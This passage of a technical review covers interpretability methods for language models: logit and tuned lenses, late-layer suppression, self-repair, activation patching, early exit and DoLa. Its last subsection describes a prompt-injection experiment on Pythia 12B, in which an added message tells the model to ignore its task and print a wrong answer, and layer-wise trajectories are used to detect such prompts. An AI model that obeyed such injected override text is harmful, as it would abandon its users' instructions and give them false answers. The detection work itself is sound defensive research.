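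However, the gap between the wrong and right answers' probabilities is a poor measure of suppression. Suppose a middle layer gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.10 and the right answer 0.05, and the last layer gives them 0.50 and 0.25. The gap grows from 0.05 to 0.25, even though the right answer's probability rises fivefold and the difference between the two logits stays the same. The gap also had to be positive at the last layer, because the researchers chose prompts that the model got wrong.

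A constant bias toward "1" may be a simpler explanation. The base versions of Qwen and Gemma answer "1" almost regardless of the word, while Llama's answers are spread about evenly. If Qwen's last layer always promotes "1", it will promote the right answer whenever the count is 1. The model would make the same errors even if no component responded to the right count and pushed that answer down.

The probes don't settle the matter either. If a vector recorded separately that the second and third letters of "apple" are "p", a linear probe could add them up to get the count even if the model never did. Testing on new words rules out memorised answers but not this possibility. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes also did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information may never reach that position in a usable form.

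Activation patching gives somewhat better evidence, because here the researchers used differences between logits. They copied activations from prompts where the model favoured the right count into prompts with a different word or letter. One late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B moved the model away from the right count by 10 to 15 per cent of the difference between the two prompts. So there may be some real suppression, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the title suggests. It would help to remove the late components and see whether accuracy rises above a third.

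Larger models and instruction-tuned versions behaved similarly. Most of the instruction-tuned models moved between "1" and "2", and their accuracy was around 40 per cent.

### When the model should avoid a word

Sometimes the user wants the model to suppress its first answer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* asks Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers, such as the capital of France, and tells it not to use the obvious word. The model still used that word in 44 per cent of its answers when the word's probability without the instruction was at least 0.8, and in 5 per cent when it was below 0.2.

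Under the logit lens, the forbidden word had almost no probability up to layer 21 of this 28-layer model, again counting from 0. When the model avoided the word, the word's average probability peaked at around layer 25 and then fell. When the model failed to avoid it, the probability kept rising. On the most tempting questions, the word's final probability averaged 0.22 when the model succeeded and 0.86 when it failed.

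The final value is low partly because a success is defined as a case where the model's top answer avoids the word. But the definition doesn't require the earlier peak. The paper's first version applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer, which could have distorted this part of the curve. These figures come from a corrected version, for which the author reran all the experiments.

The late fall in the forbidden word's probability may involve less suppression than it seems to. On the most tempting questions, the last layer's attention lowered the word's logit by 1.2 in successes, where the model avoided the word, and by 0.8 in failures. The same layer's MLP raised the logit by 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures, so the last layer raised it overall even when the model avoided the word. The word's probability still fell in those cases, most likely because the MLP raised the logits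 of other answers more.

Activation patching supports the view that the instruction takes effect late. The study replaced the vector at the answer position with the vector from a run without the instruction. Up to layer 17, the replacement had almost no effect, since later layers could still get the instruction from earlier positions. At layer 26, it raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24 in cases where the model had successfully avoided the word. Replacing only one layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 0.10, so no single attention layer seems to be responsible.

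An instruction that names the forbidden word can also make that word more likely than it would be without the instruction. This happened in 27 per cent of failures and 13 per cent of successes.

### Why would training produce suppression?

One possible reason is that suppression prevents overconfidence. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the model's top prediction is right nine times in ten. If the model gives that prediction a probability of 0.99, its average loss is 0.47. A component that lowers this probability to 0.90 reduces the average loss to 0.33, even though it lowers the right answer's probability in nine cases out of ten. Training would favour this component, but it would usually look harmful to anyone measuring only the right answer's probability.

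The copy-suppressing head fits this explanation. McDougall and colleagues found that it makes GPT-2 Small's predictions less certain and reduces overconfidence, while most of the model's heads make predictions more certain. They warn that this could be a side effect of something else.

Another possibility is that the head corrects naive repetition. Once "Adobe" has appeared in a text, it is more likely to appear again, so early layers may learn to predict recent words too readily. The head does little to suppress words such as "of" and "the", which are common everywhere and don't become much more likely after one appearance. This is consistent with the head correcting repetition, but McDougall and colleagues point out that it is also consistent with their other explanations.

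One of those explanations applies only to models like GPT-2, which use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score the output. In such a model, a token's initial vector tends to promote the same token as the next word, and a later head might have to undo this. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Pythia models use separate matrices and still show some copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues suggest examining versions of a model saved during training to see whether these heads form at the same time as heads that copy.

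Later layers may also need to cancel earlier results, which otherwise stay in the residual stream. When Claude worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, 49 had to replace the intermediate results 21 and 42. Suppression neurons could do some of this cancelling, but the arithmetic experiment didn't test that.

### Self-repair

Researchers often test a component by ablating it, which means removing its output or replacing it with a neutral value. But later layers may then make up for the loss, an effect called self-repair. Wang and colleagues noticed this effect when they ablated the name mover heads in GPT-2 Small and other heads started to copy the right name instead.

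In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They found that late MLPs normally lower the score of the model's top token, but lower it less when the layer that promoted it is ablated. When they ablated one attention layer on a factual question, a later attention layer also contributed more to the answer.

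Suppression can therefore produce self-repair without any backup. Suppose an early head raises an answer's logit by 4, and a later component lowers it by 2 in response. If we ablate the early head, the later component also stops lowering the logit. The logit then falls by only 2, and we would underestimate the head's contribution by half.

When McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation by later heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes a similar effect in the last MLP of Pythia-160M. Typically, the neuron that compensated most for an ablated head had been lowering the token's score and lowered it less after the ablation.

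Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of this compensation isn't a response to damage at all. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the verdict. Instead of just removing these neurons' signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$, where 1 is normal, 0 is neutral and −1 is the signal from the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict. The contribution followed roughly a straight line:

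$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component is a "counterweight". For example, if $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -2$, it contributes −1.5 normally, 0.5 when the signal is neutral and 2.5 when the signal is reversed. The component follows the same rule in all three cases, although an ordinary ablation would make it look as though a helpful backup had switched on.

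Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. They chose components whose weights raise or lower words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. The relationship was linear only between normal and fully reversed signals. Still, in the intact model, the clearest counterweights worked against the right verdict on statements that the model judged correctly. This suggests that some components in these models normally oppose the right answer, and that others usually outweigh them.

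Self-repair can also hide suppression. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the copy-suppressing head in layer 10, the repeated token kept its high score, and the negative head in the last layer then suppressed it more. So if ablating one late component doesn't restore the right answer, others may still be suppressing it.

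## How can the explanations be told apart?

A right answer can drop in rank because the lens decodes a layer inaccurately, because the model is computing an intermediate step, because attention has copied a wrong answer from the prompt, or because some component lowers the answer's score. All four can produce the same curve, so we need other experiments to tell them apart.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right | Tests |
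|---|---|---|
| Readout artefact | The dip shrinks under a better lens and has no matching effect on the model's output | Compare lenses on the same vectors; change a vector and compare the effects on the lens and the output |
| Intermediate step | A lens can decode the step during the dip, and changing the step changes the answer | Swap the step for another one; patch activations |
| Copying from context | The fall depends on the misleading text and on heads that attend to it | Read matched prompts with the same lens; ablate those heads |
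| Suppression | Some components contribute negatively to the answer's logit, and the dip disappears without them | Attribute logit changes to components; ablate those components |

### Reading the same vectors with two lenses

To test for a misreading, we can save the vectors from one run of the model, decode them with both the logit lens and the tuned lens, and follow the same token through the layers. Both lenses decode the same vectors, so any difference between the results comes from the lenses.

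Balogh made this comparison on the 204,800 Wikipedia positions. At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, the correct token ranked first 10.8 per cent of the time under the logit lens and 19.0 per cent under the tuned lens. The gap was about 6 to 8 percentage points in most of the early and middle layers and disappeared at the last layer. Neither average fell at any layer up to layer 8, so the tuned lens raised the curve without changing its direction. These averages don't show how many individual tokens dipped under one lens but not the other.

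A dip that remains under the tuned lens may still be an artefact, because an affine map can't decode everything. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested Gemma-2-2B on prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". The logit lens decoded no right answers in the first 16 layers, and with tuned lenses, answers appeared only two to five layers earlier. Yet a small neural network trained on the right answers got about 91 per cent of these sequences right from the vectors at layer 5. Billa concludes that the early layers encode the answer nonlinearly. But the trained network could have learned that Thursday follows Wednesday, in which case the vector only needed to contain "Wednesday". A more powerful readout that finds the answer therefore doesn't show that the model had already worked it out.

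### Does the lens respond to what the model uses?

Belrose and colleagues ran two experiments to check whether the tuned lens depends on the same features of a vector as the model does. In the first, they used causal basis extraction, which finds the directions that matter most to the lens and removes them from the model.

To remove a direction $v$ of length one, they set the amount of the vector that lies along it to the average over a dataset:

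$$r(h, v) = h + \big((\bar{h} - h)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

Replacing a vector's amount along one direction with the average amount leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. If the average is 5, a vector with 7 along that direction now has 5. The replacement is the average instead of zero because a network may rely on a direction always having a large value, even if the value carries no information about the text. Setting it to zero would then do damage unrelated to lost information.

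The influence of a direction is the average KL divergence between the lens's predictions before and after the removal. With $f$ for the lens, it is

$$\sigma(v) = \mathbb{E}_h\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\Big]$$

An optimiser uses a sample of 131,072 tokens to search for the direction with the greatest influence, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. The researchers then remove each direction from the model's own vectors at that layer, run the remaining layers and measure how much the final output changes.

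At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its influence on the model. No direction influenced the lens strongly but the model only weakly, so the lens did not seem to rely on features that the model does not use. It was less clear whether the model relies on features that the lens does not use. Even the directions with the least influence on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens.

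This correlation compares only the sizes of the effects. Removing a direction could raise the probability of "dog" under the lens and lower it in the output, and the two influences could still be equal. The other experiment, stimulus-response alignment, therefore compares which tokens become more probable and which become less probable.

For this test, Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at each layer of Pythia 160M. At one position at a time, they replaced what the vector contained along these directions with what it contained on a different, randomly chosen text. They recorded how the lens's prediction changed (the stimulus) and how the model's final output changed (the response). Let $S_i$ and $R_i$ be the changes in token $i$'s log probability under the lens and in the output, each measured relative to the weighted average change over all tokens. The alignment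 is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i S_i R_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i S_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i R_i^2}}$$

The weights $w_i$ are the model's original output probabilities, so the thousands of very unlikely tokens don't dominate the result. The alignment is 1 if the two sets of changes are proportional, around 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they tend to be opposite.

On average, alignment was higher in later layers, and it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. A dip in an early layer is therefore weaker evidence about the model than a dip in a late one. An early layer's change to the vector may lower the score of "Paris" under the lens but hardly affect its final score, or even raise it.

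But weak alignment doesn't prove that an early dip is an artefact. If a vector encodes "France" and later layers turn it into "Paris", altering "France" will affect different tokens in the lens's prediction than in the model's output, even if the lens decodes the vector correctly. The results are also averages over many texts in two small models, so they don't show whether a dip on a particular prompt is real.

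### Reading matched prompts with the same lens

We can test whether a fall depends on the context by writing two prompts that differ only in the suspect text and following the same token with the same lens in both. Liu compared one-sided and balanced labels this way because a bias that affects both prompts equally can't explain a difference between them.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* uses the same design to test an instruction to avoid a word. Without the instruction, the word's probability rose almost identically on questions where the model would obey once instructed and on equally tempting questions where it would fail. With the instruction, the two groups separated in layers 22 to 27. The choice of words is therefore unlikely to explain the late separation.

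The layer where two curves separate may not be the one that causes the difference. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) compares two formats of a question whose answer is 9.8. At layer 25 of 32, the token "9" had a probability of 22.2 per cent in the format that the model answers correctly and 0.3 per cent in the other. The paper asks whether this layer causes the failure or is only where the failure becomes visible. In an earlier example, the effect became visible only after the layer that caused it, because a user's opinion reached the answer position several layers before the logit lens showed any sign of it.

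The measure can also place the separation too early. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) looks for the earliest layer at which a question and a reworded version of it have different top tokens. In early layers, the top tokens are often close to arbitrary, so they may differ long before anything relevant to the answer does. The difference between the logits of the right answer and a chosen alternative would be less sensitive to such noise.

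### Attributing a fall to components

To find out which components caused a fall, we take the layers over which the rank gets worse and calculate how much each attention head and MLP changes the answer's logit, using the dot product given earlier. We then do the same for the leading rivals. If the answer's logit falls, the components with negative contributions are candidates for suppression. If its logit rises but the rivals' logits rise more, the cause is competition, perhaps from an intermediate step or a copied word. (This method misses entropy neurons, which act through the final normalisation.)

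A negative contribution doesn't prove suppression. In a four-layer model, for example, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found that six of the eight heads in layer 2 remove about 91 per cent of what one head in layer 0 writes (*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*). They suggest that this removal frees space in the residual stream once other components have used the information.

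The early head's output happens to align with the unembedding's row for "bottom". On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", attribution suggests that the head contributes heavily to raising "bottom" above "top". But its apparent contribution stayed the same when Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text instead. The head raises "bottom" regardless of the prompt, and the later heads largely cancel this effect.

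Under the logit lens, we would expect the prediction of "bottom" to strengthen after layer 0 and weaken at layer 2. Later heads would only have removed something that never depended on the question, but the model would appear to have found the right answer and then suppressed it. Janiak and colleagues recommend repeating the measurement on prompts with different right answers and adding activation patching. They studied one head in one small model, so we don't know how often this kind of erasure misleads people who study larger models.

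### Removing a component

Ablation tests whether a suspected component causes the dip. We replace the component's output, run the model again and see whether the dip disappears. It helps to measure the rank immediately after the component as well as at the end, since later layers may compensate for the change.

The result of replacing a layer's output depends on the replacement value. In the earlier example, a middle layer adds a constant offset that makes the right answer look worse under the logit lens. Setting the layer's output to zero removes the offset, so the dip disappears, which could be mistaken for evidence that the layer suppresses the answer. Replacing the output with its average keeps both the offset and the dip. A dip that disappears only with zeros is therefore more likely to be an artefact than suppression aimed at this answer.

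*Fragile Reasoning* treats a component as a cause of an error if the model answers correctly once the component's output is set to zero. This rule is too generous because almost any damage to a model tends to make its output more even, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. That lowers a confident wrong answer's score and so improves the right answer's relative position. We should check that the right answer's own score rises, and that removing random components of the same kind doesn't work as well.

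Ablation can also miss a real cause. If two heads both copy the wrong answer and either alone is enough to rank it first, removing one leaves it ranked first.

### Moving activations between runs

Activation patching requires three runs of the model. Lincroft and colleagues use the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". We run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations, then run it on the Colosseum prompt to get the normal output, "Rome". In the third run, we use the Colosseum prompt but replace one activation with the corresponding one from the first run. If the model outputs "Paris", replacing that activation was enough to change the answer.

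In one illustration, the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the vector moved from the position of "Tower" at layer 20. After the move, the model still answered "Paris". So a vector can lead the model to output a token that the lens doesn't rank first.

Copying an activation from a run that gives the right answer into a run that gives the wrong one tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the activation is necessary for that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an output C that depends on two components, A and B.

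| | Restore A alone | Break A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | C fails |
| C needs either A or B | C recovers | No effect |

Liu found this kind of mismatch. Copying the outputs of four heads from the balanced prompt into the one-sided prompt recovered 87.6 per cent of the difference in the probability of "dog". But ablating the heads that attribution had picked out didn't restore the right answer, and it made the model less accurate on balanced prompts. Liu concludes that these heads promote labels in general, and that a few heads in different layers account for most of the effect, although no single one is essential. The patched outputs also come from a prompt with several "dog" examples, so they may just add support for "dog". The recovery therefore doesn't prove that the original outputs were suppressing an answer the model already had.

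We can change only the suspected intermediate step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does this by swapping "spider" for "ant".

Patching finds only what differs between the two prompts. If one prompt is about Angela Merkel and the other about Joe Biden, patching can locate information about the person, but not a component that promotes country names in both. It would also miss an offset that is the same on every prompt. Ordinary patching also doesn't show whether a component affects the output directly or through other components. An early head might contribute directly to the output while a later head takes that contribution as input and partly cancels it, or the early head might act only through the later one. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend separating these cases by patching the connection between two components instead of a component's whole output.

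Results can depend on the metric. Adding 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its initial probability, and may not change its rank if the logit doesn't pass another token's. Heimersheim and Nanda trust differences between logits most, but advise checking each logit separately. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or the method of altering the prompt could lead to different conclusions about the same model. It also found tentative evidence that some alterations make models behave abnormally.

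### A worked example

The following example and its test results are invented. A user writes, "My friend says Peoria. The capital of the state that contains Chicago is", and the model answers "Springfield", which we treat as one token. Under the logit lens, the ranks of "Springfield" at five layers are 40, 8, 300, 5 and 1.

For "Springfield" to drop from rank 8 to rank 300, at least 292 tokens must overtake it. If a head copies "Peoria" from the prompt, that accounts for one of them, and the intermediate step "Illinois" might also raise a few dozen related words. A fall this large more likely means that the score of "Springfield" itself has dropped, or that the lens reads the whole layer badly. It would suggest a real step if the tokens that overtook "Springfield" were names of states and cities, and a misreading if they were unrelated fragments.

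| Test | Result | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Read the same vectors with a tuned lens | Ranks of 35, 9, 7, 4, 1 | Readout artefact |
| Swap "Illinois" for "Florida" at the third layer | The model answers "Tallahassee" | Intermediate step |
| Remove "My friend says Peoria" | Ranks of 40, 8, 6, 4, 1 | An effect of the context |
| Replace one strongly negative head's output with its average | Ranks of 40, 8, 10, 4, 1 | Suppression |

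None of these results excludes the other explanations. The swap would show that the model uses "Illinois", but the dip could still come from the lens. To connect the dip to the model's use of "Illinois", we would need to see "Illinois" and related words rise exactly where "Springfield" falls.

Two explanations can also both be true. If the tuned lens improved the answer's rank at the third layer from 300 to 60, and ablating the negative head then improved it to 10, basis mismatch and suppression would both contribute. The changes in rank would be a poor measure of how much each contributes, because hundreds of tokens may have almost the same logit, and a small change can move the answer past all of them. A better measure would be how much each correction raises the answer's logit relative to a fixed set of other tokens.

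If removing the friend's suggestion and ablating the head both eliminate the dip, the head may lower the score of "Springfield" because of the suggestion. Patching in the head's output from the prompt without the suggestion would test this.

### Errors in reporting

Many studies track only the first token of a longer answer. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for open-ended questions and describes it as a convention in recent work, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* does it for words of several tokens. But other answers may start with the same token. The "9" in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* could begin 9.8, 9.1 or 9.75, so a rise in "9" doesn't show that the model has chosen the right number, and a later fall may mean only that it has dropped a wrong one. Single-token answers avoid this problem.

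Average ranks can hide what happens on most prompts. Suppose the right answer ranks 2nd on nine prompts and 30,000th on a tenth, for an average of about 3,002. At the next layer, it falls to 20th on the nine and improves to 10,000th on the tenth. The average improves to 1,018 even though the answer's rank worsened on nine of the prompts. A median would show the decline, and the share of prompts on which the rank worsened would show it more directly.

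Weighted averages can also mislead by making a large effect at one position look typical. Datta and colleagues weight each patching score by its absolute value when averaging. With this method, one score of 0.30 and nine of −0.02 average to 0.18, whereas their ordinary average is 0.012.

A study that keeps only the examples the model finally gets right cannot detect right answers that the model lost, because the right answer ends at rank 1 in every example. Billa reports the two groups separately. On arithmetic, the logit lens at its best layer was correct for 95.4 per cent of the prompts that the model answered correctly and 17.2 per cent of those it got wrong. That 17.2 per cent amounts to about 6 per cent of all prompts, all of which would be excluded if we kept only the successes. On sequences, the figures were 91.4 per cent and zero.

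Datta and colleagues made the opposite selection for their lens curves, including only examples the model answered wrongly. For patching, they required the model to favour the right count on the prompt that supplied the activations. The two experiments therefore use different examples, so their agreement supports suppression less than it seems to.

Choosing the best layer after seeing the results exaggerates its advantage. With 100 questions and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about five percentage points. If ten layers were equally accurate at that level and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring layer would on average score nearly eight points above its true accuracy. Neighbouring layers make many of the same errors, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Choosing the layer on one set of questions and measuring its accuracy on another avoids the bias.

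An early peak also needs comparing with the accuracy of the model's actual output. Billa reports that accuracy under the logit lens peaked before the final layer in four of five tasks. But on sequences the peak was 71.1 per cent, below the model's own accuracy of 77.8 per cent. The peak exceeded the model's own accuracy only on arithmetic, by about three points.

Liu took some precautions against this kind of selection. The three layers chosen for patching in Pythia-1B recovered more of the effect than all but one of the 560 possible combinations of three layers. The average combination recovered 18 per cent. The chosen layers still recovered 95 per cent or more when the examples were put in orders that the search had not used. However, these were the same eight examples, so the result may not hold for new ones.

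## Can intermediate predictions give better answers or reveal errors?

Some methods try to improve a model's answers by stopping it early, on the assumption that late layers often spoil good ones. Others assume that late layers mostly add knowledge that early layers lack, so they favour the answers that gain the most between an early layer and the last. Researchers have also tried to detect wrong answers from how a prediction changes across layers. Each method works in some settings, but the gains often disappear on other models or when compared with a simple baseline.

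### Stopping when a layer is confident

Early exit began as a way to save computation. The model decodes a prediction after each layer and stops once that prediction passes a test, usually of confidence. With a threshold $\lambda$, the model stops at the first layer $l$ where

$$\max_k\, p_l(k) \ge \lambda$$

Suppose there are two possible labels, and the right one has probabilities of 0.55, 0.70, 0.92 and 0.40 at a model's last four layers. If the model stops as soon as either label's probability reaches 0.9, it stops at the third of these layers with the right answer, whereas running every layer gives the wrong one. But if an earlier layer had given the wrong label a probability of 0.95, the model would have stopped there with the wrong answer, before reaching the layer that corrected it.

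Recent models gain little from stopping early on ordinary questions. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a stopping rule that could compare each layer's logits with the final ones, an advantage no real system has. They chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most about five percentage points. On 100 MMLU questions, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7 per cent of its layers, Llama 3 8B 0.2 per cent and Qwen2-7B none. The highest figure was 7.3 per cent, for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Early exit tended to work better for larger models, and worse for instruction-tuned models than for base models.

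This rule selects layers that agree with the final output, so it isn't designed to find cases where a middle layer is right and the last layer is wrong. It also decodes the middle layers with the model's own output head, and basis mismatch could make a settled prediction look unsettled. Looser thresholds severely reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on maths problems, which suggests that the late layers helped the model reach correct answers, although some of that loss could come from the readout.

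### Early exit when the context is misleading

Prompts with false examples are a better test, because Halawi and colleagues had already found that late layers lower accuracy on them. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for prompts whose examples may be untrustworthy. The system stops at the first sufficiently confident layer in the second half of the network, excluding the first half because its layers were often confident in wrong answers. If no layer reaches the threshold, the system gives the full model's answer to the prompt without the examples.

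They tested four Llama models on eight classification tasks, using examples with either correct or permuted labels. Two of the models had extra training to improve their intermediate predictions. The labels were arbitrary words defined in the instructions, such as "river" for world news and "stone" for sport. Permuted examples therefore contradicted an explicit instruction, so it is more reasonable to call following them an error.

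To set the threshold, Wynn and colleagues compared the system's answer with the one the model gives without any examples. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the loss on each question is

$$\ell_c = \ell(\text{answer with context}) - \ell(\text{answer without context})$$

The loss is 1 if the context turns a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 otherwise. Half of each dataset, with equal numbers of correct and permuted prompts, is set aside to choose the threshold. A statistical procedure called Learn then Test selects a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the average loss on new questions below a tolerance the user chooses. This procedure was needed because raising the threshold sometimes increased the average loss and sometimes reduced it.

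On most of the datasets, early exit beat the full model on prompts with false examples over a broad range of thresholds. For some thresholds, it also kept at least 95 per cent of the benefit of correct examples. If correct examples raised accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent, for instance, early exit would have to keep it at 79 per cent or higher. Such a threshold did not always exist, and in those cases protecting against false examples reduced accuracy with correct ones.

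The guarantee covers only the average over both kinds of prompt. Suppose 50 of 100 prompts are misleading and their context turns 15 right answers wrong, while helpful context corrects 12 answers among the other 50. The average loss is (15 − 12)/100 = 0.03, which satisfies a tolerance of 0.05, even though 30 per cent of the misleading prompts went from right to wrong. An older version of the method, which counts every negative loss as zero, would give 0.15 here and reject the threshold. Wynn and colleagues let gains offset losses because the older version is much more cautious. At a tolerance of 0.05, their version ran 53 per cent fewer layers on average. They acknowledge that neither version guarantees anything about misleading prompts alone.

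They also tested T5-Large, an older model, on reading questions from SQuAD 2.0, where some passages contain a plausible wrong answer but not the right one. The system answered without the passage for 3.0 per cent of these misleading questions and 0.9 per cent of the others. When it did so on misleading questions, the answer was better than the one using the passage 71 per cent of the time. The system relied on early exit alone for the other 97 per cent of misleading questions.

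### DoLa

*DoLa* (Chuang et al., 2023) introduced decoding by contrasting layers, a method based on evidence that later layers store much of a model's factual knowledge. A true answer should then gain probability in the later layers, even if it doesn't become the most likely token. The method therefore scores each token by how much its probability rises across those layers.

At every new token, the method first uses the logit lens to decode a set of candidate early layers. It picks the one whose distribution differs most from the final one, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With $m$ for the average of the two distributions, this is

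$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_L, p_l) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_l \,\|\, m)$$

Unlike KL divergence, it doesn't change when the two distributions swap places. If $E$ is the chosen layer, each token's score is

$$F(x) = \log p_L(x) - \log p_E(x)$$

and a softmax turns the scores into new probabilities. DoLa keeps only tokens whose final probability is at least a set fraction, typically a tenth, of the top token's. Otherwise a token that rose from one in a billion to one in a million would beat one that rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

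The invented figures below show how this affects the answer to the question about the capital of Illinois, assuming only the tokens "Chicago" and "Springfield" pass the cut-off. In every row, the final layer gives Chicago a probability of 0.45 and Springfield 0.40, so ordinary decoding outputs "Chicago".

| Early layer | Chicago, early | Springfield, early | Springfield under DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
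| The wrong answer leads | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Neither answer has appeared yet | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| The right answer leads | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

DoLa corrects the error if the tempting wrong answer appears in early layers and the right one in late layers. If both appear late, it leaves their relative odds unchanged. In overthinking, where the right answer leads early and then loses, DoLa increases the wrong answer's lead. Early exit would help with overthinking but hurt in the first case.

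### DoLa on other models

In *Steering off Course* (2025), Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested how well DoLa generalises by running it on ten models and two benchmarks. TruthfulQA contains questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The news part of FACTOR tests whether the model assigns a higher probability to a true continuation of a passage than to false ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

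| Model | TruthfulQA, ordinary | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, ordinary | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 | 32 | 58 | 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 | 29 | 72 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 | 25 | 67 | 67 |
| Qwen2 7B | 39 | 37 | 69 | 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 | 34 | 83 | 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 35 | 85 | 86 |
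| Qwen2 72B | 44 | 39 | 82 | 82 |

Only Llama 1, the family on which Chuang and colleagues had reported results, improved clearly on both benchmarks. These are the best results from several choices of candidate layers and cut-off, so if anything they overstate DoLa's benefit.

Part of the original improvement also came from a scoring error. Chuang and colleagues summed the scores $F$ over an answer's tokens without first applying the softmax. Unlike log probabilities, $F$ can be positive, so a long answer could score well simply because it had more tokens. When Da Silva and colleagues corrected this, Llama 1's score with DoLa fell from 0.64 to 0.52 on a TruthfulQA measure of how much weight the model gives to true answers. The score without DoLa was 0.41, so a substantial gain remained.

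They explain the failures by looking at the layers where answers appear. In the models they plot, the probabilities of right and wrong answers are both low in the early layers and start to rise sharply at the same layer. As in the second case of the Illinois example, subtracting an early layer therefore does almost nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones.

DoLa may add to the problem by choosing the early layer whose prediction differs most from the output, since this may be the layer that the logit lens decodes least accurately. Subtracting that layer's log probabilities would then subtract the lens's errors. *PruneCD* (2025) reports that, in tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DoLa often chose the earliest layer available and the resulting contrast had little influence on the output. PruneCD gets its weaker prediction by skipping eight middle layers but still running the later ones,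 so the prediction passes through the model's normal final steps. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the contrast but uses attention to choose the layer.

Small differences in the code can affect results as much as the method does. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) tested two implementations of DoLa on the same 101 questions about images. Only one calculated the divergence between layers as the original code does. For most of the nine models, the number of correct answers differed by at most one. But switching to the original calculation raised Gemma-3's correct answers from 48 to 53 and lowered Phi-3.5-Vision's from 36 to 30.

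### Trajectories as warning signs

A trajectory might reveal that something is wrong even if no single layer gives a better answer. Belrose and colleagues tested this on prompt injection, in which someone inserts text to make a model ignore its instructions. They ran Pythia 12B on questions from nine tasks, with and without an added message telling it to ignore everything else and print a particular wrong answer. They used the tuned lens to record the log probability of each possible answer at every layer, then passed these to standard outlier detectors fitted only to normal prompts.

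The table gives one detector's AUROC, the chance that a random injected prompt looks more unusual than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The baseline measures how far the middle layer's vector lies from those of normal prompts, without using the trajectory.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Middle-layer baseline | Accuracy, normal → injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
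| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67% → 0% |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54% → 0% |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 54% → 0% |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 61% → 7% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 83% → 49% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 44% → 25% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 73% → 32% |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 96% → 63% |

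The tuned-lens trajectory and the single-layer baseline both separated the prompts almost perfectly on five tasks. The baseline was better on MC TACO and SciQ, and the trajectory had a clear advantage only on ARC-Challenge. Detection was generally easiest where the attack did the most damage, so it may have depended mostly on the changed answer. The trajectory includes the last layer, so comparing it with the final answer probabilities alone would show whether the earlier layers added anything. All the injected prompts used the same wording except for the wrong answer.

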